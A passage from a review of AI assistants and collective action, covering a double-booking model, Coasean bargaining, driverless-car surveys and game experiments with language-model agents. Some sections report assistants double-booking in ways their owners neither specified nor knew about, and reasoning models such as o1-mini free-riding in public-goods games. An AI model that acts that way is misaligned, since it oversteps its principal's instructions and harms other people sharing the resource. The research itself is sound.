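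Assistants could also serve communities instead of individuals. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a large group of diners splitting up among restaurants. Each country could train a system on its own citizens' feedback, or developers could collect everyone's feedback first and form groups afterwards. They also note that separate systems may divide people needlessly, that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that systems with different goals may come into conflict. Each community would still have to combine its members' views.

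*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were built around one user but ended up involving other people. Some assistants exposed one user's stored data to another, drew sensitive conclusions about people who had never used them, or treated a bystander's words as the user's own. The review included only studies that described a risk, so it provides little evidence of how common these problems are.

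### Two bookings for every inspection

Assistants can leave all their users worse off even when each serves its own user well. Suppose 100 residents each need a visit from the council's tree inspector, who makes ten visits a day. A considerate assistant books one slot. A selfish assistant books two, keeps the one that turns out to suit its user better, and cancels the other too late for anyone else to take it. A visit is worth $40 to a resident, each day of waiting costs the resident $2, and a choice of two times is worth $4.

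If every assistant books one slot, the inspector needs ten days and the average wait is five, so each resident gets $30. A wasted slot delays everyone behind it by a tenth of a day. If the wasted slots are spread evenly through the schedule, each one adds 0.05 days, or 10 cents, to the average resident's wait. When *k* assistants double-book, the average payoffs are therefore

$$\text{considerate: } 30-0.1k\qquad\qquad \text{selfish: } 34-0.1k$$

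| Other residents whose assistants double-book | Payoff with a considerate assistant | Payoff with a selfish assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30.00 | $33.90 |
| 50 | $25.00 | $28.90 |
| 99 | $20.10 | $24.00 |

The selfish setting earns its user $3.90 more in every row, but when everyone chooses it, each resident gets $24 instead of $30. The residents are in a social dilemma, even though every assistant does exactly what its user wants.

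In general, let the selfish setting bring its user a benefit *b* and cost each of the *n* users an amount *d*. It pays the individual if *b* is larger than *d*, and it harms the group if *nd* is larger than *b*. The dilemma exists when both are true:

$$d < b < nd$$

With *d* at 10 cents and *b* at $4, this requires more than 40 residents. Thirty residents could all double-book and be better off, because the extra choice would be worth $4 to each and the extra waiting would cost each only $3. Hiring two more inspectors would also end the dilemma for the 100 residents, since each wasted slot would then cost a resident only about 3 cents. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) similarly found that the ratio of capacity to users determined whether more sophisticated agents reduced or worsened overload in a game between small language models.

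The same arithmetic applies to a planning officer's time if assistants submit three versions of every application. Users may not have chosen this behaviour. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an analysis for the Australian government, point out that an agent can act in ways its owner neither specified nor knows about. A resident may ask only for a convenient time, and the assistant may double-book to get one.

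### Why the considerate assistant loses customers

Suppose two companies serve 50 residents each, and one sells a considerate assistant while the other sells one that double-books. The considerate company's customers get $25 each, and its rival's get $29. The considerate company can't help its customers by switching them all to double-booking, because they would then get only $24. But any one of them can gain $3.90 by moving to the rival. As they leave, everyone's wait grows, until all 100 residents are with the rival and get $24 each. At every stage, the double-booking assistant is better for the individual customer, so a magazine comparing the two products would be right to recommend it.

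A company that served all 100 residents would choose the considerate setting, because its customers would get $30 instead of $24. So competition causes the damage in this example, although a monopoly over everyone's assistant would have its own dangers.

Reid and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about organisations. An organisation that sets its agents to respect a shared resource is "quickly out-extracted" by others that do not, so limits must come from a framework that binds everyone. They do not analyse dealings between consumers' assistants, but their reasoning doesn't depend on who owns the agents.

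The model assumes that customers care only about their own appointments. Some people would pay for a considerate assistant on principle, though surveys about driverless cars suggest that many approve of considerate machines mainly when other people use them.

### When an assistant spares its user the embarrassment

The chapter on cooperation in Gabriel and colleagues' report is the fullest early account of this problem. The main risk it describes is that assistants will give many people a powerful way to pursue their own interests without the social norms and concern for reputation that usually restrain them.

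In the booking example, a resident who phones the council to reserve two slots has to ask a clerk, who may remember. If the embarrassment and effort cost the resident $5, double-booking by phone leaves them $1.10 worse off, so nobody does it. An assistant that books silently removes that $5 cost, which puts the residents in a dilemma even though their values have not changed.

Gabriel and colleagues add that cooperation may be easier to destroy than to restore. If people avoid double-booking only while most others do the same, widespread double-booking could end that restraint, and withdrawing the assistants might not bring it back. They therefore doubt that laboratory tests can show assistants are safe for society. They want continuous monitoring that includes people who don't use assistants, and suggest that regulators may need the power to reverse a release, much as aviation authorities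 can order recalls.

The chapter relies largely on analogies, such as software that buys up tickets for resale. Embarrassment never did much to restrain ticket touts, so that case is better evidence that automated self-interest is dangerous than it is for the claim about norms. Assistants could make reputation matter more in some settings, because a booking system can record every late cancellation, including those a clerk might forget.

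*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each user gains by handing as much as possible to AI rather than checking the results responsibly. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) considers how agents built on the same model may interpret a shared message in the same way. Even considerate assistants could cause congestion this way. If a hundred copies of one assistant learn that Tuesdays are quiet, they may all book Tuesday, or all avoid it because they expect a rush.

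*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) claims that aligning each agent does not guarantee good behaviour by the group. It acknowledges that the studies it cites define alignment in different ways, and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The booking model assumes that its agents are perfectly aligned, so it supports the claim as a matter of logic, but not as a prediction about real assistants.

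### The case for assistants that bargain

The most developed opposing case is Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote the report on assistants with many others, but he wrote this essay in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by a private deal if bargaining were cheap. Usually, finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the result costs more than the deal is worth, so governments impose general rules instead.

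Krier expects personal agents to remove most of these costs, and *The Coasean Singularity* also predicts a dramatic reduction. In one of his examples, a child with asthma lives on a street that delivery trucks use. The family's agent asks a high price for letting diesel trucks through, and the delivery company's agent either pays or picks another route. A neighbour in labour can use the street for free to get to hospital. When a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition and name a joint price almost at once.

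Assistants could help with the tree inspector in the same way. Suppose they draw up a binding contract under which 80 residents book one slot each, and which lapses if anyone withdraws. The 80 who sign get $28 each. If one of them withdrew, everyone would go back to double-booking and get $24, so each has a reason to stay. Few people would phone 99 neighbours to arrange this, but assistants could do it in seconds. Gabriel and colleagues also expect assistants to make verifiable commitments and to help gather the critical mass of cooperators that many collective-action problems require. Here the critical mass is 41, because 40 residents who booked one slot each would get $24, the same as if everyone double-booked, and a smaller group would get less.

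The 20 residents who stay out of the contract get $32, so everyone would rather be one of them. A skilful assistant will therefore try to keep its user out while others sign. Gabriel and colleagues warn that commitment can also be a form of coercion. If Rita's assistant pays for a table at the sushi restaurant before Robert's has replied, he can only go along or eat elsewhere. He may trust her less afterwards, without realising that her assistant was responsible.

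Easy bargaining also achieves little if people can break the deal. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model firms that replace workers with AI and so reduce the consumer spending on which all the firms depend. They conclude that even if every worker had an AI agent to bargain for them and negotiation were frictionless, it would fail. Workers can bargain only with their own employer, while much of the harm falls on other firms. If *M* of the *N* firms form a coalition, it takes into account only *M/N* of the lost spending, and each member still gains by breaking its promise. Rivals also cannot verify how much a firm has automated, which makes a binding contract impractical.

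A booking system, by contrast, records every booking, so the residents' contract would be fairly easy to enforce. Krier's proposal is therefore strongest where others can observe what an agent does and a court or an automatic deposit can penalise cheating. It is less clear whether agents can write good contracts for themselves. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a benchmark for studying how self-interested agents bargain, and notes that research has largely not explored contracts that language-model agents negotiate and carry out themselves. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes plans for a small trial in which agents propose dinners and negotiate community decisions.

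Krier accepts that the state must enforce contracts, and that agents cannot bargain with someone who wants to release a pathogen. He also accepts that somebody must first decide whether trucks have a right to use the street or families have a right to clean air, since that determines who pays whom. He leaves this decision to existing law and democratic politics. But deciding democratically requires combining people's conflicting views, which is the problem personal assistants were supposed to avoid.

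Krier's answer to people who hold out for an absurd price can still reward them for overstating what they would accept. When a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into one offer with a common price. Krier argues that homeowners then do best by answering honestly. But if every homeowner must be satisfied, the common price has to be at least the highest figure entered. The owner who entered it can raise the price by asking for more, and will gain as long as the developer still agrees.

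Inequality is another problem. A poor household may accept payment for dirtier air because it needs the money, and *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) warns that people with more powerful models may get better deals. Krier suggests publicly funded agents, modeled on public defenders. These would guarantee everyone an assistant, but not one as good as a rich opponent's. He would use equal votes instead of bidding for questions about a community's values, so residents would again need a voting rule.

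### Who has to agree to each remedy

The remedies differ most in how many people have to consent before they work.

| Remedy | In the booking example | Who has to agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | a fine of more than $3.90 for double-booking | lawmakers, and an authority that can detect breaches | slow, and too blunt for small courtesies |
| Provider defaults | every assistant books one slot unless told otherwise | every provider that customers could switch to, and users who leave the setting alone | a provider that refuses gains customers |
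| Norms built into the assistant | the assistant declines to waste slots that others need | developers, and users who accept the restraint | customers can leave, and people disagree about norms |
| Prices or quotas | a charge for each wasted slot, or one booking per resident | the council | the resource needs an owner |

Gabriel and colleagues favour law where society already has a clear rule, such as paying for goods in a shop. Developers can build the rule into the assistant, and penalties can ensure that no provider gains by breaking it for its customers. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that anyone could write such rules for every dilemma. One example is whether a person should buy a ticket for neighbourhood fireworks they can see perfectly well from the street. They want assistants to handle such cases by learning social norms, applying them to new situations and keeping up as the norms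 change. Such an assistant could handle far more situations than a statute, but it would restrain only the customers who kept using it.

Prices, by contrast, change what a selfish assistant does. A wasted slot costs each of the other 99 residents 10 cents, so the council could charge $9.90 for it. An assistant whose user gains only $4 from a choice of times would then book one slot, even if it ignored the neighbours' interests. A shift worker who would lose $15 by getting the wrong time could still pay for two, and the council could spend the money on extra visits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas arrive at the same formula for their automation tax, which charges each firm for the harm it does to others.

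A limit of one booking per resident is simpler and treats rich and poor alike, but it does not help the shift worker. The council also has to stop assistants from opening second accounts. Reid and colleagues list pricing, quotas and circuit breakers, which slow or pause all use when the total passes a threshold.

Krier proposes nested layers, with the law outermost, then the provider's terms, then the user's wishes, and he expects competition to make assistants loyal to their users. In the booking example, that loyalty is harmful only until the council sets a charge or a quota, which it can do without any provider's consent because it runs the booking system. Nobody is in a similar position to charge for a colleague's attention or the tone of public debate. Protecting those depends mostly on norms and provider defaults, which are the easiest remedies for a competitor to undercut.

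## What surveys and experiments with people show

In the booking example, customers leave the considerate assistant because the selfish one serves them better. Surveys about driverless cars are the best-known evidence that people would make this kind of choice themselves while hoping everyone else chooses differently.

### Whom a driverless car should save

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016; reprinted with annotations in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan ran six online surveys of 1,928 Americans between June and November 2015, paying each participant 25 cents. They asked about a self-driving car that cannot brake in time and must either hit the pedestrians in front of it or swerve and kill its passenger. A utilitarian car does whatever kills fewer people, while a self-protective car always saves its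 passenger.

In the first survey, 76 percent of respondents judged it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, though only 67 percent expected real cars to work that way. In the second survey, which varied the number of pedestrians, only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved.

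Participants in the third survey imagined themselves in the car, some with a relative beside them. Even those who imagined a relative rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of a moral scale, but they did not want to buy the car. The fourth and sixth surveys found similar gaps.

| Survey | Question about the utilitarian car | Median answer | Median for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | How likely are you to buy it, on a scale from 1 to 100? | 19 | 50 for a self-protective car |
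| 4 | How many of 100 points do you give it as a car for yourself? | 33 | 50 as a car for other people |
| 6 | How likely are you to buy a car if the law requires this programming? | 21 | 59 without such a law |

The fifth survey asked whether the law should enforce the sacrifice. People gave the sacrifice a median morality rating of 70 out of 100, but average support for enforcing it stayed below 50 in every scenario. They were more willing to support enforcement for algorithms than for human drivers.

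Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, and a simple calculation supports the description. Suppose a million people each own a car and spend equal time driving and walking. Once a year, one of the cars must kill either its only passenger or ten pedestrians. The table gives a person's yearly risk of dying this way, in chances per million.

| | Everyone else's car is utilitarian | Everyone else's car is self-protective |
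|---|---|---|
| Own car is utilitarian | 1 | 11 |
| Own car is self-protective | 0 | 10 |

A self-protective car lowers its owner's risk by one in a million, whatever other people buy. If everyone buys one, everyone's risk is ten times what it would be if everyone bought a utilitarian car. In MIT News' *Driverless cars*, Rahwan says that "everybody wants their own car to protect them at all costs."

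The usual remedy is a law, but Bonnefon and colleagues fear that requiring utilitarian programming could lead to more deaths. They cite an estimate that driverless cars could prevent up to 90 percent of accidents. Suppose a country has 10,000 road deaths a year, of which driverless cars would prevent 9,000, and utilitarian programming would save another 50 people a year. If the law put buyers off and delayed the switch by a year, 9,000 more people would die, and utilitarian programming would take 180 years to save that many. The argument is sound if the law would delay the switch, but the evidence for a delay is what people said about driverless cars, which they had never used.

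### How well the dilemma has held up

Respondents in these surveys spent no money, so a stated likelihood of buying of 19 out of 100 does not predict actual sales. Even the self-protective car scored only 50. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that their results describe opinion at the very start of a public debate and may not last.

In their commentary *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017) object that the study's scenarios described only part of the situation. Participants imagined being passengers and may have forgotten that car buyers are pedestrians too. The commentary argues that a fuller description could remove the conflict between people's moral judgments and their buying intentions. But the people in the table above already know that they walk as much as they drive, and a self-protective car is still the safer purchase for each of them, because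 their own car doesn't protect them from other people's cars when they are walking. Reminding people that they are also pedestrians therefore gives them a better reason to vote for a law than to buy a utilitarian car.

Another complaint is that real accidents seldom offer a choice between two certain deaths. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) replaced certain death with a chance of serious injury. Participants programmed a car either to hit a wall, which endangered them as the driver, or to drive on towards five pedestrians. Most chose the wall, but fewer did so as the risk to the driver rose or the risk to the pedestrians fell. In one experiment, 111 people set the level of risk to the pedestrians at which their car should swerve. On average they set it below the risk to the driver, so they would accept a larger risk to themselves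 to spare five others a smaller one.

de Melo and colleagues then told 200 new participants how earlier participants had supposedly chosen. People who heard that most had picked the wall were more likely to pick it themselves. Many still picked it after hearing that most had not, although a purely self-interested player would never do so. The other drivers were a computer script, however, and the injuries were imaginary.

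People's answers also depend on the role they imagine themselves in. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, randomly assigned 325 people in Germany to judge accidents as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Those judging as passengers were the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those judging as pedestrians were the most willing. Across the experiments, though, majorities in all three roles would give up their own life to save several others. Because participants might have been trying to look good, Mayer and colleagues repeated the test with an indirect questioning technique that hides individual answers, and the willingness to sacrifice oneself remained. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, also found a "surprisingly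 high willingness" to sacrifice oneself.

These studies asked how a car should act, but the dilemma arises when people decide which car to buy. Mayer and colleagues cite a survey by Liu and Liu in which participants were more willing to pay extra for self-protective cars than for utilitarian ones. The gap between people's moral judgments and the cars they would buy has therefore appeared again in a separate survey, but no study has observed it in actual purchases, since nobody sells the two versions side by side.

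The dilemma over whether cars should put their passengers first may never arise with driverless taxis. According to *Goodness behind a wheel*, driverless vehicles already operate in some American cities. People who hail a driverless taxi choose a ride, while the company decides how its cars drive. The company has to worry about injured pedestrians as well as nervous passengers, so its incentives differ from those of a private buyer. The dilemma could still arise if rival companies competed by promising to put passengers first. It would probably concern ordinary settings, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, since those matter on every trip.

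*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* predicts that owners who could program their own cars would favour people like themselves, or their own families. To remedy this, it proposes legislation, which the participants in 2015 mostly opposed.

### Deciding in advance

People behaved better in a milder dilemma. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch had 1,225 volunteers play computer games that posed a social dilemma, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019). In the first experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, 96 Americans in simulated groups of four chose ten times whether to run the air conditioning in a stopped car, which was comfortable but bad for the environment. The half who programmed the car beforehand left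 the air conditioning off more often than the half who decided on the spot, regardless of how selfish or generous they considered themselves.

In *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, Carne summarises four further experiments that tested the limits of this effect. The effect persisted when people could reprogram the car during the game, and it also appeared in an abstract game with no cars. One experiment found that it arose because people who were programming gave less weight to the short-term reward. Gratch had expected the opposite result, because earlier work suggested that people care less about others when somebody else acts for them.

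De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People who instructed a machine agent to respond for them refused unfair offers more often than people who responded directly. So did people who wrote down their answers to every possible offer in advance, with no agent involved. The higher refusal rate may therefore have little to do with the machine. Planning for every case seems to make people think about general rules of fairness.

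This kind of fairness can prevent agreement. In a longer negotiation with a counterpart who kept making unfair offers, people who acted through agents were less likely to reach a deal. Assistants that bargain for their users could cause more deadlocks for the same reason.

Buying a car is also a decision made in advance, so planning ahead cannot be enough to overcome self-interest. One likely explanation is the difference in stakes, since leaving the air conditioning off is slightly uncomfortable, while a utilitarian car could kill its owner. The games also had several rounds, and participants adjusted their programs to what the others did, so cooperation could encourage more cooperation in a way that buying a car does not. De Melo and colleagues also compared two ways of making the same choice, while Bonnefon and colleagues compared what people want for themselves with what they want for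 others. Someone could cooperate more when programming and still hope that others cooperate first.

The way people instruct an AI also affects how honestly they behave. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants reported die rolls and could profit by misreporting them. About 5 percent cheated when they reported the numbers themselves, according to Scientific American, compared with 88 percent when they could give an algorithm a goal instead. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development explains that the group giving a goal set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Another group had to state exactly what the machine should report for each roll. Cheating increased as the instructions became vaguer.

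This helps reconcile the results with de Melo's, whose participants had to specify what their car would do. A person who turns a dial towards profit never has to write down a lie. Instructing today's assistants is more like turning the dial, since a resident asks for a convenient appointment and lets the assistant decide how to get it. But lying about a die roll doesn't harm the other participants, so the experiment is weaker evidence about cooperation than about honesty.

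Delegation may help most when a group needs people to keep their promises. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which six players each started with 40 tokens. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 tokens into a common account. If the account reached 120, everyone kept their remaining tokens. Otherwise, they had a 90 percent chance of losing them. If a player's 20 tokens will complete the target, contributing them leaves the player with 20, while keeping all 40 leaves an average of 4. The danger is that players lose faith in one another halfway through, which an agent that sticks to its program does not do.

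Eight of the 12 groups of people reached the target. Among groups that delegated, 13 of 15 succeeded with ready-made agents and 7 of 8 with agents they had customised. With so few groups, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favour of delegation about one time in six even if delegation made no difference. Mixed groups of people and agents did about as well as people alone, with 11 of 16 succeeding. Participants wrongly believed that the agents contributed less than people did.

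*The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, a Chinese experiment, again found that people who programmed a car in advance cooperated more. When the system made an initial choice that participants could change, a more cooperative default also led to more cooperation in the end. This supports the idea that providers should set considerate defaults, at least while customers have no rival product to switch to.

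Other kinds of assistance can weaken cooperation. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) compared automatic braking with automatic steering among drivers who had to give way to one another. The two systems affected reciprocity differently, apparently because automatic braking supports the driver's own decisions while automatic steering replaces them. A review, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

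### How deep the disagreement runs

The largest survey of opinion about machine behaviour, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), also concerned cars. Its website showed visitors two possible outcomes of an unavoidable accident and asked which the car should choose. It collected 40 million decisions from millions of people in 233 countries and territories. One of the strongest preferences was to spare more lives rather than fewer.

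MIT News reports that 491,921 respondents gave information about themselves, and that the researchers found no marked differences by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion. Countries differed more, and fell into western, eastern and southern clusters. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern of broad agreement that varied in strength, using 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several.

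People within each group can disagree a lot even when the group averages are similar. If men and women both split 60–40 on a question, gender explains none of the disagreement, but 40 percent of people still lose the vote. The Moral Machine's visitors also chose to take part, so collecting 40 million decisions from them does not make them representative of their countries.

Language models raise a wider range of questions than cars. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers and encouraged them to discuss values and controversies with chatbots. The participants lived in or came from 75 countries, and the dataset includes samples matched to the British and American populations. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the data to study personalised models, each person first wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. They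 then wrote their own prompts, rated replies from up to four models between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest.

PRISM records how strongly people felt and who they were, which pooled comparisons leave out. But because participants wrote their own prompts, two of them rarely rated the same replies. If Ruth rates a reply about abortion at 30 and Leo rates one about gardening at 90, the difference may come from the topics, the replies or their standards for "Perfect".

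A later dataset, Community Alignment, fills part of this gap. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the dataset includes 2,582 prompts judged by at least ten people each, and that 66 percent of all its comparisons are in languages other than English. The paper also reports that language models tend to give much the same answer every time, which prevents people from revealing what they want. If all the replies to the branch question include a warning, someone who wants a refusal can only choose among warnings. The replies in Community Alignment were therefore deliberately generated to differ from one another, and models trained on the resulting comparisons learned diverse preferences better.

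The amount of disagreement in a dataset depends partly on the replies that researchers offer participants. Wojtowicz and colleagues found less disagreement about replies from language models than about trolley problems, but the gap might have been smaller if the replies had differed more. Careless answers, however, can make people who agree appear to disagree.

### The search for cycles

No published study appears to have measured how often Condorcet cycles occur in people's ratings of AI replies. The available figures come from theory, elections and machine benchmarks.

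*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) considers every possible mix of the six ways to rank three replies. About 6 percent of the mixes produce a cycle. With more replies, the danger grows. If annotators draw their rankings independently at random, the chance of at least one cycle among *n* replies is at least

$$1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

for some positive constants *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub>, so it approaches certainty as *n* increases. The paper proves a similar bound for a model in which some replies are more popular than others. It also cites Kurrild-Klitgaard's 2001 study as an example of cyclic preferences in real data.

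A cycle in majority preferences among a hundred possible replies may do no harm. If majorities prefer refusal to each of the other replies, an assistant can still follow the majority by refusing, even if three clumsy, lower-ranked answers form a cycle.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. The "voters" were measures of performance such as accuracy, speed and length of output, and the options were the models. For each subject, the researchers checked every set of three measures out of six and counted the subject if any set produced a cycle among three models. The result is evidence that combining several measures can produce contradictory rankings of models. It doesn't measure how often human majorities form cycles.

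Community Alignment's repeated prompts could help researchers measure majority cycles properly, but small samples create false cycles. If 11 people compare three replies in pairs and choose at random each time, the three majorities form a cycle in a quarter of cases, even though nobody has a preference. Researchers would need enough people per prompt to rule this out, and would need to ask the same people again to check that their answers were stable. They would also need to report how often the cycle includes the most popular replies, because only those cycles leave an assistant without a majority to follow.

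### From survey answers to rules

Some of the Moral Machine's researchers also worked on *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu et al., 2017), which proposes using the Moral Machine's data to make decisions. The system would learn a model of each participant's preferences, average the models, and use the result to choose in dilemmas that nobody had voted on.

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines how averaging people's preferences can leave a minority with less than its share of influence. Suppose 70 percent of people care only about the number of victims, and 30 percent care equally strongly but only about the victims' ages. The average puts a weight of 0.7 on number and 0.3 on age. If every combination of the two features is equally likely, the minority gets its way in about 26 percent of the cases where the groups disagree. Following a randomly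 chosen person would raise that to 30 percent.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) makes the more basic objection that a system that scores well on such a benchmark agrees with the survey, so its designers have used survey data as a stand-in for moral facts. Defenders can reply that public opinion is a reasonable guide where people don't agree on the moral facts. But that argument supports making the decision democratically, and an online game with self-selected players is a poor substitute for a democratic decision.

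Mayer and colleagues describe guidelines from an ethics commission of Germany's transport ministry that neither require nor forbid sacrificing a few people to save many. The guidelines do forbid a self-driving car from sacrificing people who did not create the danger, such as pedestrians, to save its passengers. A car carrying ten people must therefore not swerve into one bystander to save them, although most survey participants prefer to save the larger number.

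A survey can show whether passengers and pedestrians would both accept the commission's rule, whether they change their minds after hearing the reasons for it, and how many say they would refuse to ride. Only ridership data can show whether they actually would refuse. Survey results also cannot refute the commission's argument that those who create a risk should bear it.

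## What experiments with AI agents show

Surveys about driverless cars show what people want from a machine that acts for them. Researchers can also put AI agents into a collective-action problem and record what they do. Most of these experiments use groups of language-model agents, which read the rules as text, reply with a choice and then read what the others chose.

### Who pays for enforcement

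In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents running on the same model played a public-goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups. Each group multiplied its members' contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally. Members of one group also received 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend on sanctions. They could spend a token to reward another member with one token or to punish them by taking three away. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed each round, so none could build a reputation. If all seven joined the group with sanctions and contributed everything, each ended the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

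Sanctions can stop free riding, but an agent has to pay for them. Suppose all seven agents have joined the group with sanctions and one of them contributes nothing, which earns it an extra 15.4 tokens. Six punishment tokens would take away 18, making this unprofitable. If the free rider then started contributing, each of the others would gain 4.6 tokens a round, so an agent that spent all six punishment tokens would recover them within two rounds. But it would gain more if another agent paid. Enforcement is therefore also a public good, and agents can free ride on it.

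The design follows a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach with human participants. Most participants ended up in the group with sanctions, and they punished more often than they rewarded.

| | Mean contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | – | 1.66 |
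| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

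The o1 and o3-mini models, which reason at length before answering, contributed less than the others. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning can lead a model to choices that are rational for the individual but bad for the group. The explanations from o1-mini fit this account, since they often presented free riding as the best way to maximise its own payoff. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned with more effort. All the reasoning models also came from OpenAI, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of the rest of the company's training.

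Every model rewarded more than it punished. Rewarding leaves the group with more tokens, because a reward only moves a token between members, while a punishment destroys four. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understand deterrence.

An institution that makes people cooperate can reduce cooperation among AI agents. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raises people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) gave the same option to groups of four agents built on small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Final contributions fell in four of the nine models he could compare, in one case by 53 percent of the endowment. They fell most in the models that spent the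 most on punishment.

### What newer models do

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their games in early 2025. A year later, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public-goods games and a shared-resource game. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time when they play a prisoner's dilemma once.

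A model's cooperation rate was easier to predict from its developer than from its size, generation or reasoning ability, but rates for the same developer's models were not consistent over time. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 percent with Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent with Gemini 3. The rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 reached 48.4 percent. A company that upgrades its agents could therefore get much less cooperative ones without seeing any sign of the change in the usual benchmarks.

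The gap between the top and bottom of this ranking partly reflects whom the models played. The nine most advanced models, including Claude Opus 4.6, faced only fixed programs, such as one that copies its partner's last move, and played each combination once. The other 16 also played one another, five times per combination. A partner's behavior can strongly affect whether a model cooperates. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 5 percent of the time after its partner had not. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which on average cooperated 91 percent of the time with generous partners and 18 percent with extortionate ones. Copies of such a model might cooperate with each other but stop when a few selfish agents join them.

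Models that cooperate equally often can also differ in when they stop. Most games had a known length of ten rounds, so no agent could retaliate after the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth.

Llama-3.3-70B contributed more than people did in the 2025 experiment, but in Affonso's games it cooperated only 14 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 22 percent after its partner had not. The two experiments used different payoffs, group sizes and prompts, and only the first let every agent join a group with sanctions. A model's cooperation rate in one game is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave in another.

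### Sharing a fishery and a battery

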